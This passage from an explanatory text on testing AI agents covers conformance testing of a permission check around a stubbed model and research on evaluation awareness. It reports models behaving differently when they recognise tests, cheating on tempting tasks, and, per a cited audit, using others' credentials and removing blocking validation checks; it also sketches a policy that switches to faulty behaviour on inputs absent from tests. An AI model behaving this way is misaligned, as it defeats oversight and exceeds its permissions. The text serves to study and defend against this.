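A separate language model judges each conversation, and it can make mistakes. To evaluate the method, Lin and colleagues used another model as an auditor, with access to the agent's source code and policy. The auditor upheld 150 of the judge's fault reports, but human reviewers confirmed only 86 of those. The published false-alarm rates of 1 to 7 per cent rely on the auditor's labels, so they may be too low. For important requirements, the tester should write down the correct behaviour before exploring the agent.

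### Testing the code around the model completely

The ordinary code around a language model is still suited to complete testing. This code controls which tools the model may call, checks permissions and passes on results. To test it, the tester replaces the model with a stub, or mock, a small program that accepts the same calls and returns prepared answers.

Kohl and colleagues at BMW and Amazon Web Services describe structural tests in which the agent's code records every tool call in a trace, and the test compares the trace with the expected calls. In one test of an assistant for drivers, prepared answers replace the model's during a vehicle check. The real model takes over when the driver asks for winter tyres, and the test passes if the agent books the right appointment.

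In their tests, Kohl and colleagues executed all but one of the 136 statements in the assistant's code, but statement coverage does not make a test suite complete. They acknowledge that structural tests cannot find every error, such as a missing feature. Testing the code against a finite state machine, as in the W-method, catches a missing feature if the specification includes it.

Suppose an airline wants its agent to cancel a booking only after the customer presses a confirmation button. Each confirmation allows one cancellation, and the customer can withdraw it. The permission check has two states:

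| State | Customer confirms (y) | Customer withdraws (n) | Model calls the cancellation tool (x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| U (unconfirmed) | Move to C | Stay in U | Refuse, stay in U |
| C (confirmed) | Stay in C | Move to U | Cancel, move to U |

The input x separates the two states, and the empty sequence and the sequence y reach them. For k = 0, the W-method gives five tests: nx, xx, yyx, ynx and yxx. The last test catches code that does not use up the confirmation, because such code would cancel a second time. Allowing for k extra states takes 5 · 3^k tests. If the stub answers instantly and the computer runs a thousand tests a second, all 32,805 tests for k = 8 take 33 seconds.

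The stub has to make calls in every order the suite requires, including orders such as xx that a sensible model would avoid. With the full suite, the proof covers whatever the model does, as it did for the supervisor around a recurrent policy.

This check would have stopped the airline agent from cancelling without confirmation. The confirmation must come from the button, because if the model decides whether a customer's message counts as confirmation, y is a label from an unverified detector, like the vehicle's label for a clear path.

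A confirmation for one booking must not allow the cancellation of another. To prevent this, the developer can give each booking its own copy of the check and test separately that every event reaches the right copy. Similarly, if the card tool returns only "match" or "no match", the banking agent cannot read out the security code, and the developer can verify this by testing the tool without the model.

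The permission check must also run where the agent cannot edit or bypass it. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI's audits found models that used other people's credentials and removed validation checks that blocked their progress. If the agent can edit the permission check or read a database password, the proof is irrelevant.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that formal checks for vehicles and robots concentrate on components and interfaces whose correctness can be specified, without treating the language model as a trusted core. The paper sets out a research agenda and leaves open how to combine different kinds of evidence into one claim about a whole system.

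### Agents that recognise tests

Anyone who relies on a test result assumes that the policy behaves in use as it did in the test. This assumption can fail for language models because they can recognise that they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) introduce a benchmark for this ability and warn that test results lose validity if models behave differently in use.

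In conformance testing, an agent's recognition that it is being tested is an extra state that the tests may never leave. Suppose a vehicle's policy contains two three-state controllers, one correct and one that fails to restart its countdown when a person steps back into the path. The policy starts with the correct controller and switches permanently to the other when a camera frame contains a detail that the test simulator never shows. The policy has six states, which is within the bound for k = 3. It nevertheless passes all 32 maximal tests for that bound, and it would pass a suite for any larger k.

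Longer test sequences don't help, because the input that triggers the switch is missing from the test alphabet. The tester uses the same symbol, p, for a simulated pedestrian and a real one, but the policy responds to them differently. For a language-model agent, the missing input might be a customer record with the small irregularities of real data.

Replacing databases and websites with copies makes the reset reliable, but the copies may give inconsistent answers, which can show the model that it is being tested. According to Infobae, OpenAI has warned that a model can notice such inconsistencies even when the conversation comes from real use.

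### How often models recognise tests

On 3 November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published one of the most direct comparisons of model behaviour in tests and in deployment. According to Infobae, they tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models' reasoning included references to being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases.

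All six models respected warnings less often in the tests than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their results seem to depend on how they interpreted the test. They succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but in only 22.8 per cent when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data. The researchers caution that they could match tests with real cases only approximately. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so OpenAI still considers the test useful for comparing models.

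Anthropic examines its models' internal activity as well as their words. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports figures from the company's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the audit conversations, a judge concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped one of its choices. Three earlier models scored 32, 35 and 36 per cent. cheema criticises the card for not estimating how much the recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

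*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 per cent of runs instead of 34 per cent, while its predecessor's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The results come from a single task, and the author calls them very tentative.

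Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements about being tested have little effect on their behaviour. However, a small average effect can hide opposite changes, as the two groups in OpenAI's study show. The finding also covers only recognition that models put into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could partly distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of the six models examined.

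Researchers can also change this internal activity. Ivanov quotes an Anthropic system card in which suppressing one signal associated with tests led to a moderate increase in misaligned behaviour. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because only the signal changed, but obtaining it requires access to the model's internals. Even with such access, researchers may not notice that a model has recognised a test. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

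A tester who cannot inspect the agent's internals can run the same task with and without telling the agent that it is a test. A difference in behaviour refutes the assumption that the agent acts the same in tests and in real use, but finding no difference does not confirm it, because the agent may have recognised the test both times. Comparing test results with recorded behaviour in real use is more informative. In a post on long-running models, OpenAI recommends tests that match real runs in content and length.

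Random sampling has the same weakness. If every test episode contains a cue that never occurs in use, then even a large number of successful episodes can't put an upper bound on the failure rate when the cue is absent. The permission check's tests avoid this problem because the check's code treats a call from the stub exactly like a call from the real model.

### What the tester may claim

If the permission check passes a complete test suite and code inspection confirms the state bound, the tester can claim that the check never lets a cancellation through without a confirmation, whatever the model does. The claim extends to the whole agent only if every cancellation must pass through the check. It doesn't cover what the agent tells customers or whether it chooses the right booking.

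A state machine mined from recorded runs supports conclusions only about those runs. The agent may have more or fewer states than the machine, because one label can cover many different states and two labels can lead to the same behaviour. Researchers who use such a machine should report the number of runs, how they chose the labels and which rare transitions they removed.

The tester can claim an upper limit on the whole agent's failure rate for a stated source of tasks and a fixed version of every component. The tester should also report how often the agent showed signs of recognising the tests and, if known, how its behaviour differed in real use. Without a comparison with real use, the claim covers only behaviour under test conditions.
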